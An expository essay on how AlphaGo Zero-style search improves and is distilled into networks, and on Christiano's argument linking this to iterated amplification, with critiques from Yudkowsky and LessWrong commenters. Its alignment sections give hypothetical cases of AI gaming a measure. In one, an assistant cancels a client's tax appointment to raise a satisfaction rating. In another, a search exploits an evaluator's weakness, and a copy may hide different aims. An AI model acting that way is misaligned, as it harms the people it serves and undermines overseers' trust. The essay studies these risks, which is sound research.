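- A search that discovers an excellent line late has no simulations left to raise the count of the move leading to it, although the move's average changes at once.
- Fractions with a small denominator are coarse. Five simulations can express only multiples of 20 percent.
- A move with no visits gets no credit, whatever its value.

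They also bound the gap between the counts and the exact solution. If the solution stays fixed during the search, no move's probability differs by more than (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of moves, N is the number of simulations, and the counts include one extra visit per move. The bound is about 18 percentage points for three moves and eight simulations, and about the same for Go's 362 possible actions and 1,600 simulations. This is a worst case, but it means that 1,600 simulations are not excessive for Go.

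The experiments used MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, and replaced the visit counts with the exact solution. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with at most 18 actions, the modified program learned faster and scored much higher than the original at five simulations per move, but the two performed similarly from 24 simulations on. At five simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target. At 50, the target no longer mattered, and the remaining gain came from using the exact solution inside the tree, where most positions still have few visits.

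The exact solution only partly fixes the problem. In the altered example, it gives the sacrifice about 7.5 percent, and the policy's value falls from 0.19 to 0.17 instead of to 0.1. The value still falls because the search counts an unexamined move as 0.

### The Gumbel variants

Gumbel AlphaZero, which Ivo Danihelka and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes how the search picks candidate moves and what the network learns from them. For each root move, it adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, then searches only the k moves with the highest sums. Because the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the move with the highest sum is an exact random draw from the network's policy.

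After evaluating the candidates, the program plays the one with the highest

G(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)),

where q(a) is the move's value in the search and σ is an increasing function. Suppose the first two terms alone would have picked one candidate, but the full formula picks another. The new pick is behind on the first two terms, so it must be ahead on the last, and its value must be higher. Each time, the program plays either a draw from the old policy or something better than that draw. On average, then, it does at least as well as the old policy, even if it examines only two moves, provided that the values q are correct.

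In the altered example with two simulations, the two candidates include the sacrifice about 29 percent of the time. If the program then always plays the better candidate, its expected value is 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.1, or about 0.36, compared with 0.19 for the network alone and 0.1 for the visit counts.

With more simulations than candidates, the program runs a knockout. It divides the first batch of simulations among all the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. For the training target it ignores visit counts and uses

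π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(q(a)/η),

which is the gradual update from the two-state problem. A move without visits gets a fill-in value, a mixture of the network's evaluation of the position and the average value of the moves searched. In the altered example, when a search misses sacrifice, the fill-in value is close to the 0.1 of the other moves. The target then stays close to the network's policy, and sacrifice keeps its chance of a try in a later search.

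Wu and colleagues report that the Gumbel variants perform well with as few as two simulations per move. More simulations still help, and their timing during training matters. One schedule started with two simulations per move and rose to as many as 200 by the end of 300 training rounds, using the same total budget as a constant 16. Such schedules produced stronger players in 9×9 Go and Othello than a constant number of simulations did. One likely reason is that a long search guided by an almost random network mostly averages poor evaluations.

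### Stronger operators and wrong values

The Gumbel update uses a single step size η for all the moves at a position. The step grows more aggressive with the visits to the most visited move, so a move with one visit gets the same trust as a move with 50. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren and colleagues give each move its own step size:

π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(A(a)/η(a)), with η(a) = η₀ · (1 + σ²(a)/τ²)

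A(a) is how much better move a looks than the policy's average, σ²(a) is the estimated variance of A(a), and η₀ and τ² are constants. The variance falls as the search visits a move more often, so the move's probability can shift faster and further from the one the network assigned.

Oren and colleagues trained programs at 9×9 Go with 64 simulations per move, five times for each method. The new operator finished 107.8 Elo points above Gumbel AlphaZero on average, enough to win about 65 percent of games. They then added a network output that evaluates each move separately, so that unvisited moves no longer share one fill-in value. This increased the lead to 277 points, or about 83 percent of games. The same output made ordinary Gumbel AlphaZero weaker.

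A second test isolated the effect of search by giving every program the same network in 9×9 Go and chess, with budgets from 8 to 256 simulations. The new operator with the extra output was strongest at every budget. Without that output, it was sometimes weaker than the ordinary Gumbel search at 8 and 24 simulations. Oren and colleagues had tuned it at 64 simulations, so its settings may explain the weakness, but the best way to combine evaluations seems to depend on how many there are.

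These operators are forms of greedification, so they can't guarantee improvement when the evaluations are wrong. In the original example, if the true value of capture is −0.5 but the network evaluates it at 0.5, the search still produces the target 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The policy's estimated value rises from 0.03 to 0.325 as before, but its true value falls from −0.27 to −0.425. A real search would also look at positions beyond the capture, which may expose the error, but it evaluates those with the same network.

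Repeating a trained network's evaluation of a position doesn't help either, because the network normally returns the same number each time. Repeating a rollout does add information, since rollouts are random and their errors average out. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that several copies of an ordinary tree search started from one position therefore grow similar trees and reach similar conclusions. Their method makes the parallel simulations choose moves at random, so that they examine different positions, and counts any that reach the same position as one. It matched or beat the usual parallel search methods in most of their tests, which included chess and full-size Go.

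## Distillation: what the network keeps of the search

Distillation is meant to train the network to produce in one call what AlphaGo Zero's search produces with up to 1,600 calls. How much the network keeps depends first on which record of the search it learns from.

### Recording the move or the visits

For Hex, Anthony and colleagues compared two kinds of record. A chosen-action target keeps only a*, the move the search visited most. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then

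L_CAT = −log π(a*|s),

where π is the apprentice's policy. A tree-policy target keeps every move's share of the visits, n(s,a)/n(s), and the loss becomes

L_TPT = −Σ_a [n(s,a)/n(s)] · log π(a|s).

In the eight-simulation example, the search visited "block" twice and "capture" six times, while the network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The chosen-action loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and it reaches zero only when the network puts all its probability on capture. The tree-policy loss is 1.03, and it reaches its minimum of 0.56 when the network gives block a probability of 0.25 and capture 0.75.

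For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues put the prediction of the winner into the same loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_search(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the network's evaluation v and the result z (+1 or −1). If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term is the tree-policy loss, where p(a) is the network's probability for move a. The third term, with c = 0.0001, penalises large network weights θ so that the network does not just memorise its training games.

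AlphaZero's value output v is trained on games in which the search chose the moves, so it estimates how well the search will do from a position, not how well the network would do alone. Playing enough games at full search strength would have taken Anthony and colleagues too much computation, so they trained their value network on games that the apprentice played by itself.

### Why the cost of a mistake matters

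Anthony and colleagues trained two Hex networks using 100,000 positions labelled by plain tree search, one to predict the search's chosen action and the other its tree policy. The chosen-action network failed to predict the search's move in 47.0 percent of positions, and the tree-policy network in 47.7 percent. Despite its slightly higher error rate, the tree-policy network was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 57 percent against the other.

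An error rate counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes reduce the chance of winning far more than others. Suppose one network makes mistakes in 48 of 100 positions, and each lowers its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 4.8. If another network makes 47 mistakes, 46 of that size and one that loses 50 points, its total is 54.6.

Visit shares carry some of this information about how bad a mistake is, because a search divides its visits between moves of similar strength and soon gives few to a bad one. If a network gives 90 percent probability to the search's second choice and 10 percent to its first, the chosen-action loss is 2.30 however the visits were split. The tree-policy loss is 0.53 above its minimum if the visits split 51 to 49, but 2.22 above it if they split 99 to 1. Training on visit shares therefore corrects the second mistake more strongly. The shares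 also help the next search, which uses the network's probabilities for all the moves, not just the favourite.

Silver and colleagues found a larger mismatch between prediction and strength when they used human players instead of search as the teacher. They trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games from the KGS Go server, with the move the human chose as the target. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3 percent of the moves, while the network trained by self-play for three days predicted 49.0 percent. But when both networks guided the same kind of search, the self-play network was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

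A network that predicts human moves well plays like people, including where they play badly. The self-play network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. This comparison is less even, because error in predicting the winner was weighted at only a hundredth of the usual amount in the human-trained network's loss, to avoid overfitting.

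### Training on the apprentice's own positions

A network that learns only from an expert's games is trained only on positions that experts reach. When it plays alone, its own mistakes lead to positions unlike those in its training games. If each move carries a 2 percent chance of this, the network will reach such a position within 50 moves in about 64 percent of games, and from then on it will have few relevant training examples.

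Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, addresses this by training the apprentice on positions from its own play. The expert labels each position with the move it would have made, and the apprentice then trains again on the old and new examples together. The data also takes less work to collect, because the expert never has to play whole games.

In Hex, the first 100,000 positions came from games played by a reduced search of 1,000 simulations per move. Anthony and colleagues then ran three rounds of DAgger, each adding 100,000 positions from the latest apprentice's games. They took only one position per game because positions from the same game are similar and so add less information. The network gained 120 Elo points, but some of that gain may come from having four times as much data, since they did not report a run that added the same number of positions from the search's own games.

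Using one pass in place of 10,000 simulations, the final network won 87 of 162 games (54 percent) against the search it had copied. With so few games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 46 to 61 percent, so the two were roughly equal. An earlier Atari project had trained a network on 800,000 search moves, using the chosen action as the target, but that network played well below the level of the search.

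Online expert iteration combines DAgger's growing dataset with an expert that improves each round, and it clearly outperformed a version that discarded its data every round. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts that used search, so the networks had by then learned more than those earlier searches could find.

### How much strength the search still adds

AlphaGo Zero's training games suit a network that guides a search, but when the network plays alone, it reaches positions unlike those it learned from. Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament without search, playing its most probable move each turn. It achieved a rating of 3,055 Elo, compared with 5,185 for the full program.

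On the Elo scale, a player who is d rating points behind has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. For a gap of 2,130 rating points, this is about five wins' worth of score in a million games. That figure is too small to check by playing and depends on chains of results against players of intermediate strength, but it shows that the network alone was far weaker than the search.

The network still played strongly without search. Its rating was only 89 Elo points below that of the original AlphaGo, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. That gap implies an expected score of about 37 percent for the network in games between the two.

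*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) made the same measurement in chess for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. It also tested a player that looks one move ahead by evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the best.

| Program | Most probable move | One move ahead | Full search | Expected score of the most probable move against full search |
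|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 | 1 in 210,000 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 | 1 in 55 |
| Leela (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 | 1 in 27 |

The Go and chess gaps are not directly comparable. The chess programs searched with 400 simulations, while AlphaGo Zero had five seconds per move, enough for up to 20,000 simulations at the speed of its training games. Frequent draws also keep chess ratings closer together.

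A large gap between the network and the search does not mean that distillation failed. The Hex apprentice could catch up because it copied a fixed search that used no network. AlphaGo Zero's search uses the network and grows stronger with it, so the gap would close only if the training loop reached a fixed point.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues later tested how much of a search a large network can learn when the only aim is to play well without searching. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of winning chances. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

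In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, this network reached a rating of 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish it was distilled from. That 412-point gap gives the network an expected score of about 8.5 percent against Stockfish. They conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach. On Lichess, the network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people but only 2,299 against other programs, so the description "grandmaster-level" depends heavily on the opponents.

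The training target mattered here too. A smaller network solved 83.3 percent of a set of chess puzzles when trained to predict the value of every move, and 65.7 percent when trained to predict only Stockfish's chosen move. Most of this advantage seems to come from having more training data, since each position provides around 30 move values but only one chosen move.

Move values also leave out the route to checkmate that Stockfish's search found, and record only that the position was won. When several moves win, they all have values near 100 percent, so the network may start one checkmating plan, switch to another on the next move and let the game drift towards a draw. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by consulting Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99 percent.

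Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a stronger network, designed around the geometry of the chessboard. It learned from Leela's self-play games, in which the search examined 600 positions per move. Playing its most probable move, it reached a rating of 2,374, 75 points above the network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Looking one move ahead raised its rating to 2,466. An older Leela network of almost the same size but a more conventional design reached only 2,096 on its most probable move. Monroe and colleagues also found that students reached virtually the same strength whichever network design had guided the teacher's search, and they suggest that the teacher's strength matters far more than its design.

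The distilled network is weak in long forced sequences. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested it on positions where one side can force checkmate. The network had to preserve the forced mate with every move, without using search.

| Length of forced mate | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the network alone | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

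Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is the wrong way to prepare a network to play without one. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search afterwards, and the training positions come from games played with search. To remove both problems, they trained the network further through self-play without search, rewarding it for game results. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising.

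Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to about 94.9 percent, but the best version gained only 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points, which is probably an overestimate because it is the highest result from many runs. The mismatch therefore seems to explain little of the gap between network and search, unless much longer training would bring larger gains.

For comparison, a copy trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8 percent of them, more than any other version, but lost 730 of 1,000 games to the network it started from and won 169. As with the human-trained Go network, a better score on a prediction test came with much weaker play. Puzzles are designed to contain a decisive move, which most positions in a game lack.

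### Paying for strength in training or in play

If a network can learn part of what a search does, a program with more training should need less search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another. On the 9×9 board, he also varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions.

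Ten times as much computation in training let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation per move. A program that needs 225 units per move could manage with 15 after ten times the training, and with one after a hundred times. No further reduction is possible once the search evaluates only one position, since the program must run its network at least once per move.

The rate surprised Jones, who had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less computation than gaining it through training. His explanation is that a search has to improve the decision in only one position, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might arise. But training is done once and search is repeated on every move, so training is the better use of computation for a program that will play many games. Jones measured the rate on small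 boards, where the best programs matched perfect play, and it may be different for Go or chess.

A larger network can hold more of what a search finds, but each call takes more compute. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) estimated from Connect Four and Pentago that, if the same trends hold in Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero might have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. In a timed game, though, a network that size could run far fewer simulations.

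### Signs of look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might be recognising patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead within a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for learned look-ahead in a Leela network trained on an earlier model's searches (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

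In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network handles each square of the board separately for much of its computation, so Jenner and colleagues could interfere with what it stored for h4, where no piece stands yet. They ran three tests across the whole set:

- They overwrote the network's internal values for the square of the player's next move but one with values from a slightly altered position. In one middle layer, this did enough damage on average to cut a 50 percent probability for the right move to 13 percent. Other squares, apart from the few with an obvious role, mattered much less.
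- They deleted the single connection that carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this was enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or lower, although the network has about 1.5 million such connections.
- They trained a simple probe to read the future square from the network's internal values. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

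The first two tests are the strongest evidence because they change the network's choice, whereas a probe may find information that the network never uses. The training targets contained only visit shares and game results, not lines of play, so the network developed this look-ahead because it helped to predict them. But the puzzles were ones where looking ahead was especially likely to help, and Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later identified more of the components involved in the same network's look-ahead.

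The network can find a winning move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move this Leela network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. The winning move was usually a sacrifice, and the later layers tended to replace it with a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

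To check whether the training target was at fault, they also ran Leela's training search on the same puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the winning move, so the target would have been right. But such positions had probably never come up in training, and the network favored safe moves, as it does to good effect elsewhere. The later layers still add a lot to the network's strength, since stopping one layer early lowers its rating from 2,268 to 1,670.

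### Choices, strength and procedure

Saying that a network has distilled a search can mean that it makes the same choices, that it plays as well, or that it carries out something like the search internally. A network can do one of these without another. The Hex apprentice matched its teacher's strength, although networks trained the same way had chosen different moves from that teacher almost half the time. The Leela network carries out some of the search procedure internally but is still hundreds of rating points weaker than the program with search.

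In a game, anyone can measure strength by playing matches. If a task has no score, the most direct check on distillation is how often the model's answers agree with those of the slower process, but in Hex the network that agreed more often was the weaker player. The rate of agreement also does not show whether the remaining disagreements are harmless. This matters more in iterated amplification, where distillation is supposed to preserve the overseer's aims as well as the skill.

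## The argument from AlphaGo Zero to iterated amplification

Christiano's comparison needs a training loop that carries over aims as well as skill. It matches AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification part by part.

| Part | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | One network, which gives move probabilities and an evaluation | The model A |
| Starting point | Random play | A policy already close to aligned |
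| Slow process | Tree search, with up to 1,600 calls to the network | H, consulting many copies of A |
| What the model learns to predict | The search probabilities | The amplified answers |
| Check from outside | The result of the game | Nothing external |
| What makes the final decisions | The search | The amplified process |

AlphaGo Zero still uses search after training ends. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano wants to use A the same way. The amplified process makes the decisions using quick judgments from A, so a mistake by one copy of A does harm only if the rest of the process fails to catch it.

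Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later critic and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, accepted the comparison. He wrote in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification" trains AlphaGo Zero's network.

Christiano's post takes about two minutes to read and does not set out its argument in steps, but the argument needs four claims:

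1. AlphaGo Zero became very capable by applying an improvement operator to its own policy again and again.
2. Open-ended tasks have an improvement operator too, such as splitting a question into parts or thinking about it for longer.
3. That operator can preserve alignment, so a policy that tries to do what its overseer wants will still do so after amplification.
4. The training step can preserve alignment as well.

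If all four claims hold, repeating the cycle could produce a system that is both powerful and aligned. Christiano cautiously writes that thinking longer "might" preserve alignment, and that if powerful AI systems happen to resemble AlphaGo Zero, an operator that preserves alignment might get researchers much of the way to an aligned AI. The post never discusses the fourth claim, but the conclusion depends on it, because a model that learns from an aligned team's answers could still pick up different aims.

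### The reward inside the operator

Christiano presents AlphaGo Zero's improvement operator as an alternative to optimising a reward function. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the operator has a reward inside it. The search looks for moves that lead to a result of +1, and the rules of Go determine which results those are. Suppose the programmers swapped the +1 and the −1 and changed nothing else. The same search and the same training would then produce a program that is superb at losing. A fuller version of the shorthand would be

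A ← Distill(Search(A, R)),

where R is the rule that scores finished games. The fixed point moves whenever R does. Iterated amplification puts H where R stands, so it still needs something to determine what counts as better.

Silver and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning throughout and describe two operators. The search improves the policy, and self-play evaluates it using the winner of each game. The simplest form of Christiano's iterated amplification trains A only to predict decisions, so it has a counterpart to the search but not to the evaluation.

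His first claim still holds. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman through repeated improvement, and its learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations and sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested. The step that fits the network to the search probabilities also works the same way regardless of what improved them. So the precedent supports repeatedly applying an operator that actually improves the policy, but it doesn't show that one can have such an operator without a reward.

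### Two mistakes in Christiano's description

In *fig's shortform*, the LessWrong user fig later pointed out that Christiano's post misdescribes AlphaGo Zero in two places, both about where the external result enters the loop.

AlphaGo Zero used tree search throughout training, starting with its first game, when its move probabilities and evaluations were still random. Christiano writes that supervised learning trains the functions that produce these, and that "once we have these two functions" the program chooses its moves by tree search. This reads as if the network first learned from examples and gained a search afterwards, which is roughly how the original AlphaGo worked. The description is right if "supervised learning" means the inner step that fits the network to records of the search. Christiano goes on to describe a network trained to match a search that improves along with it. The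 original AlphaGo had no such loop, so he evidently meant AlphaGo Zero and only explained it in a misleading order.

The other mistake is harder to excuse. Christiano describes the amplification scheme as tree search plus "using a rollout to see who wins", but AlphaGo Zero doesn't use rollouts. Silver and Hassabis list this as a difference from earlier versions in the announcement his post links to. fig considers whether "rollout" meant the whole self-play game, which does end with a winner, but rejects this reading because the phrase describes the amplification scheme, while the self-play result belongs to the training step. The description would have been accurate for the Hex program that Anthony and colleagues built.

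The argument still holds after both corrections, since it needs only a search that improves the network and a network that learns from the search. But the lack of rollouts does change the comparison. Rollouts would give every search hundreds of finished games, each scored by the rules. Without them, a search in the middle of a game relies almost entirely on the network's own evaluations, and the game's result is used later, when training adjusts those evaluations. AlphaGo Zero's amplification step is therefore more like iterated amplification than Christiano's description implies, because both rely mostly on a fallible model. Its training step is less like iterated amplification, because one of its two targets, the game's result, comes from outside the model.

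### Where thinking longer stops helping

With unlimited simulations, AlphaGo Zero's search would find perfect play no matter how bad the network was, as long as the network gave every legal move some probability. The search would eventually follow every line of play to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. A person who thinks for longer isn't guaranteed to reach the right answer.

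*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) makes the point with an imaginary Go program. The program is a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself, so it can go over the same position as many times as the programmer likes. Its move gets somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone amplifying this program naively trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 iterations. The recurrent network then starts from that state and runs another 200 iterations, and the second network learns to jump to the new end point. Because the original network was trying to win at Go, the naive amplifier assumes that the result will also try to win, and will play better.

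As an invented example, suppose the program's rating after t iterations is 2,000 − 50,000/t. After 100 iterations, the rating is 1,500. Running 200 more from there brings the total to 300 and the rating to 1,833. After 10,000 iterations it would be 1,995, and no number of iterations would bring it to 2,000. Distillation moves the program along the curve faster but doesn't change the limit. If the curve turned downwards after 5,000 iterations, nothing in the procedure would reveal it, because the network trains only on its own evaluations and never on game results.

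Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very smart by thinking for long enough. Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't consider this a strong objection because he thinks humans eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions people face, even if each human has only a short time.

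"Good enough" is a much easier target than perfect play, which helps Christiano's case. But his reply is still a conjecture about people, and a Go program can't provide evidence for it because the program's limit comes from the rules of Go. The evidence has to come from people splitting hard problems among themselves.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist's year. The reader doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, even with about 10,000 times as much total thinking time. A newcomer with a week can absorb what earlier scientists found and still have a few days to add to it, but ten minutes isn't enough even to catch up. The group could then succeed only as "human transistors", carrying out steps of a computation that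 none of them understands.

Christiano answered that a group can divide up the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory is whatever satisfies two constraints, one person can hold the first constraint and another the second, without either holding the theory. He asked for examples of knowledge that can't be divided this way. He argued that anything people can write down formally can be divided this way, and that intuition then serves mainly to reach the same results faster than the formal steps would.

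Another reader raised the same problem using AlphaGo. Separate workers could each search one branch of AlphaGo's tree, because the network that guides them stays fixed during a game. A program that refined its intuition while comparing branches would be harder to divide this way, because what it learned in one branch would have to reach the others. Christiano replied that a worker in one branch can rerun another entire branch as a subproblem. Running the full tree this way would be hopelessly slow, but iterated amplification runs only a few of its nodes and replaces the rest with calls to the trained model.

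Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He asked whether people who each start from arithmetic, learn algebra within a day and then stop could ever invent it together. Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break such tasks into small pieces, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about these demonstrations two years later, Christiano reported reasonable progress on easier physics questions that raise the same difficulties, but called it "much slower than I had hoped". The claim that open-ended tasks have an operator as dependable as tree search therefore still lacked the kind of evidence that AlphaGo Zero had provided for Go three years earlier.

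### Supplying an aim and preserving one

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano grants that tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. When the post reappeared on LessWrong in January 2019, a reader called Gurkenglas asked how anyone knew this. Another commenter, Ofer, answered that tree search maximises whatever computable measure it is given, and that strong enough optimisation of an imperfect measure goes wrong.

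Suppose the personal assistant from the earlier example runs a tree search over possible weeks for the client and scores each week by the satisfaction rating the client is likely to give on Friday. The search soon finds that weeks without the tax adviser get higher ratings, so the assistant cancels the appointment. This can happen even if no copy of the model is malicious. A weaker search would have done less damage, because it would not have found that dropping the appointment raises the rating.

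Christiano's alternative is to have the assistant "think longer". It drafts a plan, asks itself whether it has forgotten anything the client cares about, and revises. He says the starting policy must already be close to aligned and in some sense "want" to be aligned. More thought may then make it both smarter and more aligned.

AlphaGo Zero never met that condition. It started as a network with random weights, which isn't trying to win at Go or do anything else, so there was no aim for the search to preserve. The search and the game results supplied the aim from outside. Yudkowsky makes this point when he says the system's alignment comes from the "crisp formal loss function" at the end of the tree search. Iterated amplification would instead have to start with an assistant that is trying to help and still have one after many rounds, and no stage of AlphaGo Zero's training is an example of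 this.

Another problem is that combining good agents need not produce a good system. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine good and moral people who each operate one element of a computer by following rules, with none of them seeing what the program does. Their goodness doesn't pass into the program. One of his readers made the same point about tree search: if many agents each handle one node faithfully, their own alignment makes no difference. The result depends on whether tree search was the right method and whether the evaluation at the ends of the branches is good. For example, 1,600 honest clerks who each look at one Go position will together play good Go if they estimate how likely Black is to win, but greedy, losing Go if they count how many white stones Black has captured.

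Christiano replied that he does not rely on aligned parts combining to form an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wants to build weak agents that are free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that increases their ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. When a reader accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, Christiano answered that removing it is the goal. He listed several things that might reintroduce it, including the deliberate efforts of competing humans and the selection of ideas that spread best through a large group.

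AlphaGo Zero is a poor model for that plan. Its search optimizes for the highest evaluation, which is harmless only because the evaluation estimates the chance of winning a board game.

The two goals are also in tension. Christiano accepts that a group may not be able to reproduce a creative insight by splitting the problem up, and may have to use a brute-force search through many proposals instead. Such a search is a powerful optimiser and may find a proposal that exploits a weakness in whoever evaluates it. He hopes that the evaluation can be a much larger process than the search, and that H can split it into parts as well. But the more H's method resembles tree search, the more strongly AlphaGo Zero's success supports its ability, and the less reason there is to expect it to preserve alignment.

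### What an imperfect copy loses

Ofer, a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, thought distillation was the hardest part of the approach. Ofer wrote that an arbitrary supervised learning step that updates the network is not safe, and asked whether anyone was working on the problem. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to a later post in which Christiano proposes three lines of research. Adversarial training looks for inputs on which the model behaves badly, verification tries to prove that it can't behave badly, and transparency lets people inspect its internal workings.

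Ofer doubted that a model trained under such restrictions could keep up with one trained without them. Ofer gave a 5 percent chance that building an aligned agent by iterated amplification would take a laboratory at most twice as long as building a general AI agent by any means, a 30 percent chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60 percent chance for a hundred times. These are a commenter's guesses, made on the assumption that distillation consists only of supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe. Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach available.

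Yudkowsky also worries that imitation is safe only to the extent that it is exact, and that exact imitation is very hard. His example is Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. Building a program that plays so much like Shusaku that a scholar can't tell them apart is harder than building one that beats him. AlphaGo Zero's network didn't have to imitate its search exactly, because a move that differed from the search's choice did no harm if it won just as often.

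Whether a copy's aims can be trusted depends on how it differs from the original. A copy of a trustworthy person that is slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical would probably still be trustworthy, but a copy that only passes for that person in conversation could have any fault that people fail to notice. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program for solving Rubik's Cube. Running the program shows whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

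Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and he needs some other protection. He wants the overseer to be smarter than the model in training, which amplification is meant to ensure, and to have enough insight into the model's reasoning to notice side effects. He also wants methods for finding the situations where a model would behave worst. The trained models can then make many ordinary mistakes, as long as being less clever doesn't change what they are trying to do. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

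Imperfect copying also affects where the loop ends up. *The unreasonable feasibility of playing chess under the influence*, a LessWrong essay, argues that AlphaGo Zero's training had not yet reached a fixed point, because the full search was rated far above the network alone. A reader replied that this doesn't follow, since training may have stopped changing the network even though search still improves on it, because the network doesn't have the capacity to learn more of what the search finds.

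For example, suppose search closes half the distance between a policy's strength and a maximum of 100, and copying the result into the network then loses 10 points. A network at 80 rises to 90 with search and falls back to 80 after training. This is a fixed point of the whole loop, even though search alone would still improve the network. In iterated amplification, training could lose alignment in the same way. The trained system would then settle at a point that depends partly on what training fails to copy, rather than at Ω, the fixed point that depends only on the person and the procedure.

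### Even random play has a winner

In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner wrote that tree search works as amplification because someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the network's move probabilities at least partly tied to reality. Christiano replied that he agreed AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification, and that this concern had partly motivated some of his experiments.

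When first commenting, Steiner mistakenly thought that A would search through predictions of its own output for one that would come true once predicted. Steiner withdrew this reading on realising that the tree in Christiano's proposal consists of questions and subquestions. Steiner said this made the analogy "a lot tighter", but the point about winners still applied.

Gurkenglas objected that iterated amplification has an anchor too, because the chain of consultations eventually ends with a human who has no model to consult. Steiner agreed that this anchors the training data. But a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, and A gets no comparable signal while it is working on an answer.

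DeepMind had to make sure that every training game gave AlphaGo Zero a result to learn from, including the first games, when it played at random. Human scoring rules don't give a definite score if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories, and random players rarely settle them. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that scores any final position, and stopped any game that reached 722 moves.

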